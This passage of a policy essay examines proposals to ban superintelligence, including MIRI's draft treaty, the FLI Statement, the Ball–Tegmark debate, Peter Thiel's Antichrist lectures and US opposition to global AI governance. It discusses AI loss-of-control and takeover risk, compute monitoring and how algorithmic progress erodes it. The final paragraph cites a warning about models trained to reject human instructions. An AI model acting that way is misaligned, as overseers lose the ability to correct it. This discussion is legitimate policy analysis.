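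A ban on better chip manufacturing would probably slow ordinary electronics too, because factories that make AI chips use some of the same processes for smartphone chips. Every field that uses AI would also have to do without the more capable general models that developers would otherwise have built. Specialized research is also hard to separate from general AI research, because a technique for reading medical scans may turn out to improve AI in general. Scher and his colleagues concede that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and might need refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers.

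The precedents for restricting research are uncomfortable. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates freedom of speech. American arms-export rules also held back private work on cryptography until 1996. MIRI cites that episode, but a critic could cite it just as easily, because cryptography now protects online banking.

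Scher and his colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary here because AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so limiting computing power alone would only slow it down. People who wanted to stop science in general would have no reason to call such restrictions normally a bad idea, or to exempt most research from them. The anti-science charge is therefore wrong, but it is true that MIRI wants to stop one line of scientific research worldwide, possibly for decades, and to punish people who pursue it.

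The restrictions are meant to be temporary. Possible conditions for lifting them include years of success in solving the problems of controlling AI, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong safeguards against misuse. MIRI therefore passes the test for the purpose claim, which is whether somebody would lift the controls once the danger had passed. But Scher and his colleagues add that world leaders might also want to solve unemployment or the concentration of power first. Leaders who waited for that could keep the ban long after anybody feared extinction.

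### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, while MIRI was finishing its fifteen-article proposal. The institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reproduces the statement, whose signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and strong support from the public.

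Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the ban's supporters. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* counted more than 1,000 experts and public figures among the initial supporters. Supporters later numbered more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, according to *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The newsletter is from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had organised a one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023.

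People signed the Statement for different reasons. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control over AI as a threat to national security. Some signatories feared that workers would depend on handouts, and religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. The dangers listed with the Statement include threats to civil liberties, so at least some signatories believe they are resisting tyranny.

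The Statement is no evidence for the world-state claim, because it doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition. A national law, a treaty or a world government would all satisfy the wording. Signatories have interpreted it differently. One, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban", while Tegmark has defended it as a first step towards national safety standards. He says he left it vague on purpose, so that people could agree on the aim before experts worked out the law. That is a normal way to build a coalition, but it gave critics good reason to ask what the law would be.

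### Ball and Tegmark

Dean Ball was one of the first to ask. He had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and is now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within twenty years. But Ball reacted strongly against the Statement, and in November he debated it with Max Tegmark in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira.

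Ball's first objection was that a law would have to define superintelligence. He expects that by about 2030 an AI will have solved many unsolved problems in mathematics and will beat any human at programming and legal reasoning, without being dangerous. A law meant to stop an AI that could overthrow governments might ban this one too.

He then argued that nobody can learn whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. If private companies were forbidden to do that, some officially approved group would have to do it, and that group would have a monopoly. He thought the group might be "a global governmental cartel of some kind", which could itself be dangerous. When Shapira asked what he feared most, he said he feared tyranny more than losing the AI race to China. He imagined a small group that controlled the means of violence without real legitimacy, a protected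 middle class that lived off its privileges, and a large underclass with little power over its own life. He thought licensing AI would make this more likely.

MIRI's draft gives Ball's argument some support. One of its possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is "a globally-monitored AI development project", which is close to the cartel he predicted. Scher and his colleagues could answer that such a project would begin only after years of successful research on controlling AI, and that researchers can do much of that work on existing models. But if the plan succeeded, the American and Chinese governments might well jointly supervise the project that had the first superintelligence, and somebody who distrusts both governments has reason to worry about that.

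Tegmark replied that no such authority was necessary. He proposed ordinary national regulation, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The law would not define superintelligence. It would list harms that society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. Companies would have to show independent experts that their systems were unlikely to cause these harms. Similarly, a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must calculate that the reactor will melt down less than once in 10,000 years. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one requirement, a quantitative case that a new system would not overthrow the government.

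His main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said that it affected more than 100,000 American babies. The FDA had refused to approve the drug, and most of the victims were born in other countries. The true story would have helped him more, since the FDA had stopped the drug in advance.

Ball mainly feared that a regulator of such a general technology would expand its mandate beyond catastrophes. He thought companies and workers whose livelihoods AI threatened would press it to block harmless products too, for instance by requiring that a model cause no job losses. He said he would not worry about the results if the Supreme Court simply voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support such a law.

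They also disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Ball put the chance that AI takes control and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if governments do nothing. Shapira thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy, and it does explain why Ball would accept so little regulation. But a global authority could be dangerous even if the risk from AI is high, so Ball's warning about tyranny still needs an answer.

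Tegmark answered that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it, so each government would stop its own developers out of self-interest. If he is right, national laws would be enough and the charge of world government would fail. MIRI's team is less hopeful. It estimates that a pause in the United States alone might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up. A government might also let its developers go ahead because it wrongly believed that they could control the result.

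Tegmark's policy needs no global authority but may not stop superintelligence everywhere. MIRI's policy might stop it, but would require power over countries that never agreed to the ban. Although neither Tegmark nor MIRI wants a world state, critics are right that a ban meant to work everywhere must bind countries that don't agree to it, as Scher and his colleagues say.

The countries that refuse to join might include one with nuclear weapons. Scher and his colleagues expect American and Chinese pressure, together with access to chips, to bring in nearly every state. But they admit that some countries, such as the permanent members of the Security Council, will join only if it suits their interests. If Russia refused and managed to get enough chips, using the treaty's clause on force would be very dangerous.

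### From data centres to home computers

Even if every country joined, enforcement might have to reach further into private life each year, because better algorithms would let people train dangerous AI on fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of assurance, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. If they start with groups larger than 16 H100s, the limit after *n* years is 16 / 3ⁿ:

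| Years of further research | Largest group of chips that inspectors could ignore |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 4 | 0.2 of an H100, or about one home computer |

After roughly four years, the authorities would have to watch what people did on their own computers. The calculation is rough, since the trend may not last and home computers have too little memory for some kinds of training. But home computers are also getting faster, and a single invention can suddenly reduce the computation needed. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

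This is the critics' best argument, and it supports Thiel's remark about monitoring every keystroke. It also shows the limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 partly because bomb material is still hard to make. If enriching uranium had become three times easier every year, inspectors at some 700 declared sites could not have kept up.

Scher and his colleagues accept the argument, and it is one of their main reasons for banning research. If nobody improves the algorithms, inspectors can keep watching data centres and leave home computers alone. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers at all, and say that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". Their plan therefore restricts thousands of AI researchers to avoid monitoring everyone who owns a computer. A critic can fairly object to either the research ban or the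 surveillance, but weakening the ban would increase the need for surveillance.

The strength of the reply depends on how well the research ban works. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but Scher and his colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a different approach to AI unobserved. If they published a working method, the chip limits would immediately lose most of their effect, and governments would have to choose between much closer surveillance and giving up the ban. The draft does not commit them to that surveillance. Scher and his colleagues expect that leaders might instead weigh the risk of somebody else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

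They also argue that waiting would make inspections more intrusive. While AI models are too weak to do much AI research on their own, inspectors only need to check that nobody is training new ones. Once a model can do such research, or cause a catastrophe, inspectors must also check what people use it for, which means looking at far more private activity. In August 2025 Scher and his colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to require this. On this view, governments that fear a surveillance state would do better to act early, although a sceptic will reply that any new control looks modest when it starts.

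On the risk of tyranny, Scher and his colleagues admit that central control of chips and the tracking of researchers could be abused. They suggest keeping powers narrow, sharing control among several states and requiring transparency. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, but this is unlikely to reassure people who object to that surveillance.

They mainly reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom. If an unregulated company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, between one and ten people might hold more power than any government has ever had. Ball also fears a small group with overwhelming power, but he expects it to come from a licensed monopoly. Both could happen, and MIRI's draft guards against the danger from an unregulated company only as long as governments enforce it.

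## Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures, 2023–2026

MIRI's team proposed a research ban partly so that officials would never need to watch home computers. Peter Thiel expects controls on dangerous technology to grow into a worldwide tyranny, and since 2023 he has used Christian prophecy to explain why. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who imitates Christ and rules the world shortly before it ends. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that the word can mean a type of person, a system such as communism, or the final dictator of a world state.

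According to Reason, Thiel introduced himself in San Francisco in 2025 as "a small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal", and said that his fears about the Antichrist were his only departure from classical liberalism. Most of his argument is political, so people who reject the theology can still judge the rest.

### From Oxford to Nashville

| Date | Occasion | How outsiders know what he said |
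|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Speech at the Oxford Union, a student debating society | Video |
| 2024 | Interviews with the podcaster Joe Rogan and the Hoover Institution | Video and transcripts |
| June 2025 | Interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* | Published transcript |
| September–October 2025 | Four lectures in San Francisco | Leaked recordings |
| November 2025 | *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay written with Sam Wolfe | Published in the magazine *First Things* |
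| March 2026 | Four lectures in Rome | Press reports; the organisers banned recording |
| July 2026 | *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a second essay with Wolfe | Published in *First Things* |
| September–October 2026 | Four lectures in Nashville | Leaked recordings and an invited writer's account |

The leaks look reliable. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, a hostile account of the San Francisco lectures, draws on transcripts that its author checked against recordings, and three large news organisations also obtained transcripts. Talking Points Memo's *A Gothic Telling of Peter Thiel’s Rivalry With the Antichrist* (2026) summarises a friendly report of some 10,000 words on the Nashville lectures. That report appeared in Pirate Wires, a site whose founder works for Thiel's venture-capital firm. The hostile and friendly accounts describe the same basic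 argument.

Thiel's list of culprits has grown over the years. His Oxford speech was mainly about why technology had stagnated, and he first mentioned the risk from AI nearly 20 minutes into the 27-minute speech. In San Francisco he attacked Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg by name. In Nashville he also accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting the public's dislike of AI, according to Digi24's *Peter Thiel îi atacă dur pe Obama și pe Papa Leon*. The article relays recordings that Politico obtained of the lectures on 28 September and 5 October.

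### How fear could lead to a world state

Thiel starts from a gap in two stories about the Antichrist, a 1900 tale by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and *Lord of the World*, a novel the English priest Robert Hugh Benson wrote a few years later. In both, a gifted and charming man comes to rule the world, but neither writer explains convincingly how. As Thiel puts it, the Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember afterwards, and people submit.

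Thiel thinks events since 1945 supply the missing explanation. In 1900 nobody could imagine a weapon that might end the world. Now people can, and they might give almost unlimited power to someone who promised to protect them. If the Antichrist came to power, Thiel told Hoover, "it would be by talking about Armageddon all the time". He takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He sees nothing wrong with peace or safety, but he thinks a politician who promises them today, when the alternative is the destruction of everything, can get far more in return than one could have in 1750.

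Thiel then argues that the pursuit of safety leads to global control. If people treat climate change or nuclear weapons as an absolute priority, he says, the decisions have to be made at the highest level, not by a city such as Palo Alto. Stopping dangerous AI would require the worldwide keystroke monitoring he described in the same interview.

Thiel expects a world state's power to be permanent because nothing would remain outside it. He compares such a state to East Germany with nowhere to escape to, and suspects its taxes would be very high. He also distrusts crowds, and a world state would be the largest crowd possible, "the whole humanity closing in on itself".

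Thiel expects stagnation to make politics nastier and more authoritarian, because when the economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense. He therefore holds that dangerous technologies are in some sense "even more dangerous not to do". He expects a world state to cause stagnation, and he also thinks stagnation would help to bring about such a state.

Thiel told Hoover that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, even as an effective altruist. He approves of helping strangers, but thinks something goes very wrong when a state forces everyone to do it.

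In Thiel's account, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, people who warn of catastrophe are "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who do not know whom they serve. They ask for treaties, harmonised regulations and AI moratoriums for their own reasons, and a later tyrant takes over what they have built.

Thiel's argument about legionnaires differs from his San Francisco sentence, in which he said that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "argue for world government to stop science". That sentence is a claim about what they want, while the legionnaire argument is only about what their proposals will lead to. By this argument, Yudkowsky could love science and detest world government and still be a legionnaire. Showing that an advocate has been misquoted therefore does not answer this more careful version of Thiel's charge. Atkinson argued similarly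 in 2016, when he granted that Musk and Hawking were not luddites but said that they helped luddites.

Thiel moves between the two. In his first San Francisco lecture, he said that the Antichrist today is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer." There he likens Yudkowsky to the Antichrist himself. The claim that Yudkowsky wants to stop all science is also false, because he considered exempting biology from his proposed ban on large training runs.

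Thiel does not deny that the dangers are real. In his reading of the Bible, the Antichrist comes first and Armageddon follows anyway. He told Hoover that a world state might be established and "somehow the AI still goes mad". He wants people to seek a third way between catastrophe and tyranny, and says the religious vocabulary helps because "Antichrist or Armageddon", unlike "one world or none", presents two bad options. But he gave his San Francisco audience no plan for finding one. Reason reports that he declined to offer a "systematic formula" and told people to think for themselves.

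Thiel comes closest to offering a method when he talks about trade. He told the Hoover Institution that countries should negotiate trade treaties, but always through people who do not believe in free trade, because believers neglect the details. By the same rule, a government that wanted an AI treaty should send negotiators who distrust AI treaties. This is good advice, and it also implies that a treaty need not lead to tyranny if someone bargains hard enough over the terms.

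### Bostrom's words and Thiel's paraphrase

Thiel relies on Bostrom's vulnerable-world paper more than on any other text by an AI-safety advocate. Robinson, the host of the Hoover interview, read its key passage aloud as "what is needed is effective global governance" to solve problems of international coordination, such as "nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats". The examples sound like Robinson's own addition, because he begins the sentence again after them. He then remarked that Franklin Roosevelt may have been ahead of his time in designing the United Nations as a kind of world parliament. The transcript does not mark where the quotation ends, but Bostrom did not write the remark about Roosevelt.

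In the printed abstract, Bostrom writes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world "would require greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance". Robinson's spoken version keeps the remedy but drops the conditions, that the world is vulnerable and that people want general protection, so it sounds like a recommendation for the world as it is.

Thiel's own paraphrase a few minutes later is much less accurate. He said that Bostrom's solution included forcing people "to not have too diverse a set of views", because diverse views lead some scientists to develop technologies they shouldn't. Bostrom discusses changing people's *motives*, so that fewer are willing to commit mass murder, but he finds this inadequate. Thiel turned the idea into a demand for conformity of opinion and made it part of Bostrom's solution. He also omitted Bostrom's warning that surveillance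 could help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else.

A commenter on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky started, had already complained that the paper was "grossly misquoted" in Thiel's 2023 speech. The comment, on the post *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, quotes neither Thiel nor Bostrom, so it proves nothing by itself. The Hoover transcript makes the complaint more believable, but it is evidence of a bad paraphrase, not of an invented quotation. The same commenter noted that Thiel offered no argument against the technical case for AI risk. That is also a fair description of his later lectures, judging by the published extracts. But the technical case matters less to Thiel than to Andreessen, because Thiel can accept that AI is dangerous and still think a world state would be worse.

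### The same fear among scholars of existential risk

Thiel told Hoover that people should worry far more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon "because no one's worried about it". In his second *First Things* essay he repeats that nobody else is talking about the subject. As a statement about theology, this is wrong. Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026) calls it odd and untrue. In RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* (2026), David Gibson of Fordham University replies that American Christians have been preoccupied with the end of the world since their early revivals, and that perhaps nothing has driven their faith more.

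Thiel is also wrong about the people he accuses. In 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included a chapter by the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan, *The Totalitarian Threat*. In it, Caplan makes a better, secular version of Thiel's argument.

Caplan argues that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended because of military defeat or problems with succession. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, the founding tyrants died and their successors gradually lost the will to continue. Future technology could solve the succession problem. A dictator who lived much longer would not need a successor for a long time, and better surveillance or control over people's genes and brains could keep officials loyal. A world government would face no foreign army that could defeat it. Its subjects would also have no freer and richer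 country to compare with their own, a comparison that had helped demoralise communist elites.

Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5 per cent chance of arising within a thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more. He thought this might be worse than extinction. He also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating such a government. This warning, which is the core of Thiel's case, was published fifteen years before the Oxford speech, in a book edited by one of Thiel's chief examples of a legionnaire.

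Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020), because it would destroy humanity's future as surely as extinction would. He distinguishes dystopias that nobody wanted, dystopias that a few people force on the rest, and dystopias that most people chose. Thiel's world state would begin as the third kind, chosen by frightened people, and become the second when they could no longer undo their choice. Ord favours more international coordination against existential risks, but thinks a world with a single point of political control could raise the total risk.

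Neither Caplan nor Ord concludes that tyranny deserves priority because people neglect it. Neglect may be a reason to study a danger more, but it doesn't make the danger larger. A sounder method is to add the two risks together. Suppose permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction, and some global control on AI would cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 5. If the control raised the risk of permanent tyranny from 1 per cent to 3, the total would fall from 11 per cent to 8, and the control would be worth having. If it raised the risk of tyranny to 8 per cent, the total would rise to 13, and people would be safer without the control. If tyranny is worse than extinction, as Caplan suspected, it should count for more in the sum.

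Nobody knows the real numbers. But framing the problem this way shows that Thiel and the advocates disagree about how much a given proposal would raise one risk and lower the other.

### Thiel's money

Thiel helped start Yudkowsky's career. In 2005 he began funding the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2006 he, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit at Stanford. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* takes these facts from *The Optimist*, a biography of Sam Altman. Over the next six years the summit became a leading forum for futurists, AI researchers and science-fiction writers.

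Gizmodo jokes that Thiel will have only himself to blame if Yudkowsky turns out to be the Antichrist. The history counts against the luddite label, since a movement that hated technology would hardly have organised an annual conference with Kurzweil, who looks forward to merging with machines. It does not show that Thiel is insincere, because he may have come to see his donations as a mistake.

Thiel was the first outside investor in Facebook, co-founded Palantir and backed dozens of AI companies early on, so a worldwide limit on AI would probably cost him money. Lichtenberg writes that Thiel's Antichrist is "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". But his investments in AI have been less consistent than that suggests. According to International Business Times' *Peter Thiel Warns of Coming Antichrist in Rome Lectures* (2026), his hedge fund sold its Nvidia shares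 in the third quarter of 2025, as the San Francisco lectures were beginning.

As with Andreessen's bootleggers, a financial interest is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. Lichtenberg grants that Thiel takes the theology seriously and has long thought about it.

Palantir's products raise a harder problem than Thiel's earnings from the company. Douthat asked Thiel whether an Antichrist who had halted technological progress might still want to keep Palantir's surveillance tools. Thiel replied, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing", as quoted in The WinePress' *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican*. But Yudkowsky doesn't think he himself is building a world tyranny either. Good intentions cannot excuse a company that sells surveillance tools to governments if they do not excuse the people who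 ask for treaties.

In San Francisco, Thiel half conceded that people, himself included, can contribute to the system he fears while trying to resist it. He said that companies such as PayPal and Palantir, both of which he co-founded, try to offer alternatives to government power and "get partially co-opted".

### Replies from Yudkowsky, Belfield and the churches

Yudkowsky answered through the *Washington Post*. The Nerd Reich quotes him as saying that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's identification of AI regulation with the Antichrist "to be compatible with conventional Christian belief". This dry reply is effective against the theology but does not address the political argument, which Yudkowsky has answered elsewhere by comparing AI controls with the treaties on nuclear weapons.

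Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, titled a 2023 Vox essay *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world*. Economics supports that claim. A company that takes a small chance of killing everybody keeps all the profit but bears only a tiny share of the danger. Fear of lawsuits would ordinarily restrain it, but no one could sue after an extinction, so some authority has to stop the company beforehand. A libertarian could reply that national governments can do this, or that the law could punish near misses heavily enough to make companies careful. Both are alternatives to a world state, but they are still regulation, which Thiel treats as part of the problem.

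Christian critics have concentrated on Thiel's use of the Bible. Talking Points Memo quotes the verse about peace and safety as "For when they shall say, Peace and safety; then sudden destruction cometh upon them". The people in the verse believe they are safe just before disaster strikes, whereas AI-safety advocates warn that everybody is in mortal danger. Thiel could answer that advocates promise safety once governments adopt their controls, but the verse applies at least as well to people who dismiss the danger.

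Thiel's lectures met especially strong hostility in Rome, where he spoke from 15 to 18 March 2026 in a Renaissance palace near the Vatican. Catholic institutions publicly said they had no part in the event. The critics included Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised Popes Francis and Leo, according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*. In The Advocate's *'Agent of chaos' Peter Thiel is lecturing on the Antichrist*, the Jesuit writer James Martin said people should ignore all speculation about who the Antichrist is, because Jesus said that even he did not know when the end would come.

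*Avvenire*, the newspaper of the Italian bishops, made a more political objection, accusing Thiel of wanting to replace democracy with a "superplutocracy" that would watch over humanity and protect it from the Antichrist, as Fortune (2026) reports. Thiel's own argument also applies to him, because fear of the Antichrist can justify unchecked power just as fear of AI can. He gave the accusation some support in San Francisco, where he praised the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s as a "rogue thing" and said that anti-communists "could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse".

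Thiel knows of this danger. Paul's letters mention an unnamed force that holds the Antichrist back, which theologians call the *katechon*, Greek for "restrainer". Thiel thinks the United States is the natural candidate for both restrainer and Antichrist. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* quotes his reasoning that a power too weak to become the Antichrist would probably be a poor restrainer. Bostrom's surveillance system has the same problem, since anything strong enough to stop every terrorist could also oppress everyone else.

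In The Week's *Thiel’s ‘Antichrist’ obsession*, the historian Matthew Avery Sutton warns that when people see their political opponents as agents of Satan, compromise looks like complicity and violence can seem holy. Lichtenberg similarly argues that Thiel has closed the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of an AI law with a legionnaire of the Antichrist. Calling the legionnaires unwitting softens this a little, because people who have made an honest mistake can still be persuaded.

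### The quarrel with Pope Leo XIV

Pope Leo has called for stronger regulation of AI, and Thiel has attacked him more and more directly. *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI*, an article in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that supports the pope, describes the attacks. In San Francisco, Thiel suggested that Leo was a tool of the Antichrist. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in July 2026, he said that the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists". In Berlin on 24 September, he called him "a useful idiot for the CCP", after admitting that this might be too harsh.

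In Nashville, Thiel said that Pope Leo XIV needed something popular "to distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals" and had found it in AI. Letters from Leo replies that the pope raised AI on 10 May 2025, two days after his election, when he explained why he had chosen his name. Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution with an encyclical on labour, and the new pope saw AI as part of another industrial revolution. His encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed in May 2026.

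The dates don't rule out Thiel's explanation, because the scandals were already decades old when Leo took office. But the explanation the pope gave for his interest fits what he has done since. He has also met groups of abuse survivors in Rome, Madrid and Lourdes, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to distract people from abuse. Thiel offered no evidence for his explanation in the passages Politico published.

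The accusations about China also fit poorly with the rest of the theory. If Western governments restrain AI and China does not, China may gain, but then the restraint isn't global and there is no world state. If the rules bind China as well, the pope isn't helping Beijing. Thiel could reconcile the two by arguing that a China that won the race would impose a world state of its own. In that case the tyranny would come from a country that ignored the safety rules rather than from the peaceful humanitarian of Solovyov's story.

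### Which steps hold

The step from fear to control in Thiel's argument is sound, though his best evidence for it concerns finance rather than AI. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) quotes his description of an "incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture". He traces part of it to the Patriot Act, which the United States passed after the attacks of September 2001, and complains that it has become "quite difficult to hide one's money". Not everyone will share the complaint, but the history supports his argument. Without any electorate voting for a world financial authority, governments built these controls during emergencies, kept them afterwards and joined them up across borders.

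History gives much less support to the claim that seeking safety leads to a single world authority. Thiel says the old Antichrist stories didn't explain how the Antichrist takes power, and that fear of apocalyptic weapons fills the gap. The atomic bomb provides a test. In 1946 people were terrified of it and Einstein was campaigning for world government, yet the great powers could not agree even on the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority for atomic energy alone. Eighty years of nuclear danger have produced treaties and inspectors, but no world government. The number of national governments has grown over the same period, with United Nations membership rising from 51 states to 193.

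AI might turn out differently from nuclear weapons, because the world has survived several countries getting the bomb in defiance of treaties, whereas MIRI thinks it could not survive one country building superintelligence. Anyone who believes that has a stronger reason to demand universal control than the atomic scientists had, and this is the best argument for taking Thiel's second step seriously.

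Thiel also argues that safety rules can become global without a treaty. He told Douthat that much of the world defers to the American regulators of medicines and nuclear reactors, so nobody could design a small reactor and simply build it in Argentina. This shows that caution can spread by imitation, but not that a world state is forming, because a country that defers can stop. Countries have not always deferred, either, since thalidomide went on sale in many of them while the American regulator refused to approve it.

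If a world state did exist, Thiel would be right to fear that it might last. Caplan, Ord and Bostrom all give the same reason, that it would have no rivals. His claim that it would end science is weaker. Thiel told Rogan that only "angels or demons" could run a civilisation capable of travelling faster than light. Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, a critique from the American right, asks why a demonic regime would then give up technology. A tyrant would want any invention that increased his power. Thiel's answer is that further progress might threaten the tyrant's authority, which is true of some inventions, such as unbreakable encryption. The Soviet Union suppressed genetics for a time and also launched the first satellite. A world tyranny would probably also pay for useful research and forbid the rest.

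The claim about growth depends on how important AI is. Thiel told Douthat that its effect would be roughly like that of the internet in the late 1990s, and that it might not be enough to end the stagnation. If so, a ban on the most powerful models would slow growth somewhat but not stop it, and governments could make up some of the loss by letting people build more reactors and by approving medicines faster. If AI is far more important than he thinks, a ban would reduce growth much more, but the models would also be more capable and the warnings about them harder to dismiss.

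The last step, that people who spread the fear serve a future tyrant, is true of only some warnings. A false alarm that led to permanent emergency powers would serve him well. But a real disaster would frighten people more than any book by Yudkowsky. If an AI system killed a million people, governments would demand sweeping controls within days and would have no time to write safeguards into them. Someone who helps prevent the disaster, or gets modest rules adopted beforehand, makes a panic less likely and gives the tyrant less fear to exploit.

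Thiel's argument is most useful for examining what a bad ruler could do with the powers a particular proposal would create. A tyrant who took over the system in MIRI's draft agreement would have a register of AI chips, a list of researchers to monitor and a legal excuse for bombing foreign data centres, but no police, army or taxes. One who took over Bostrom's network of freedom tags could see and hear everybody on Earth.

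## Washington's rejection of global AI governance and the 2026 calls to slow down

In line with Thiel's warning about world government, US officials have refused since early 2025 to let international bodies set rules for AI. David Sacks, who was President Trump's "AI czar", has accused AI companies of spreading fear to shape regulation in their own favour. This position became harder to defend in 2026, when the heads of the two leading American AI companies themselves asked for a slowdown.

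### Vance, Kratsios and Sacks

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the subject of an earlier summit in the series (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

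Vance was mainly objecting to regulation, especially in Europe, and did not dismiss the danger altogether. He conceded that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (quoted in Hodges 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and grouped it with social equity and climate "catastrophism". Thiel similarly pairs Thunberg with Yudkowsky.

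At the time the UN had set up a dialogue for governments to try to align their rules and was assembling an advisory panel of experts. Neither could compel anyone to do anything. Kratsios's phrase "centralized control" therefore describes what he feared the UN might become better than what it was offering.

In a 2025 statement to the UN committee on disarmament, the United States repeated the policy and based it on national sovereignty, but added that it was ready to work with other countries "to foster innovation". In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Kratsios said without such qualifications, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, 2026). Taken literally, that would rule out even a treaty on a single subject. The fuller statements suggest a narrower policy, under which Washington will deal with other governments but will not accept the authority of an international body.

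Sacks has directed most of his criticism at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, traces his accusations from May 2025, when he said that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about" but that Anthropic was exaggerating them for headlines and had "an agenda". In October 2025 he described that agenda as a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

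In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for a body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, because he expected models to wait for testing while China moved ahead. In a clip that circulated on 1 December, he also warned that training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, was "a recipe for Frankenstein". Safety researchers have a similar fear, though Sacks blames the way one company trains its models.

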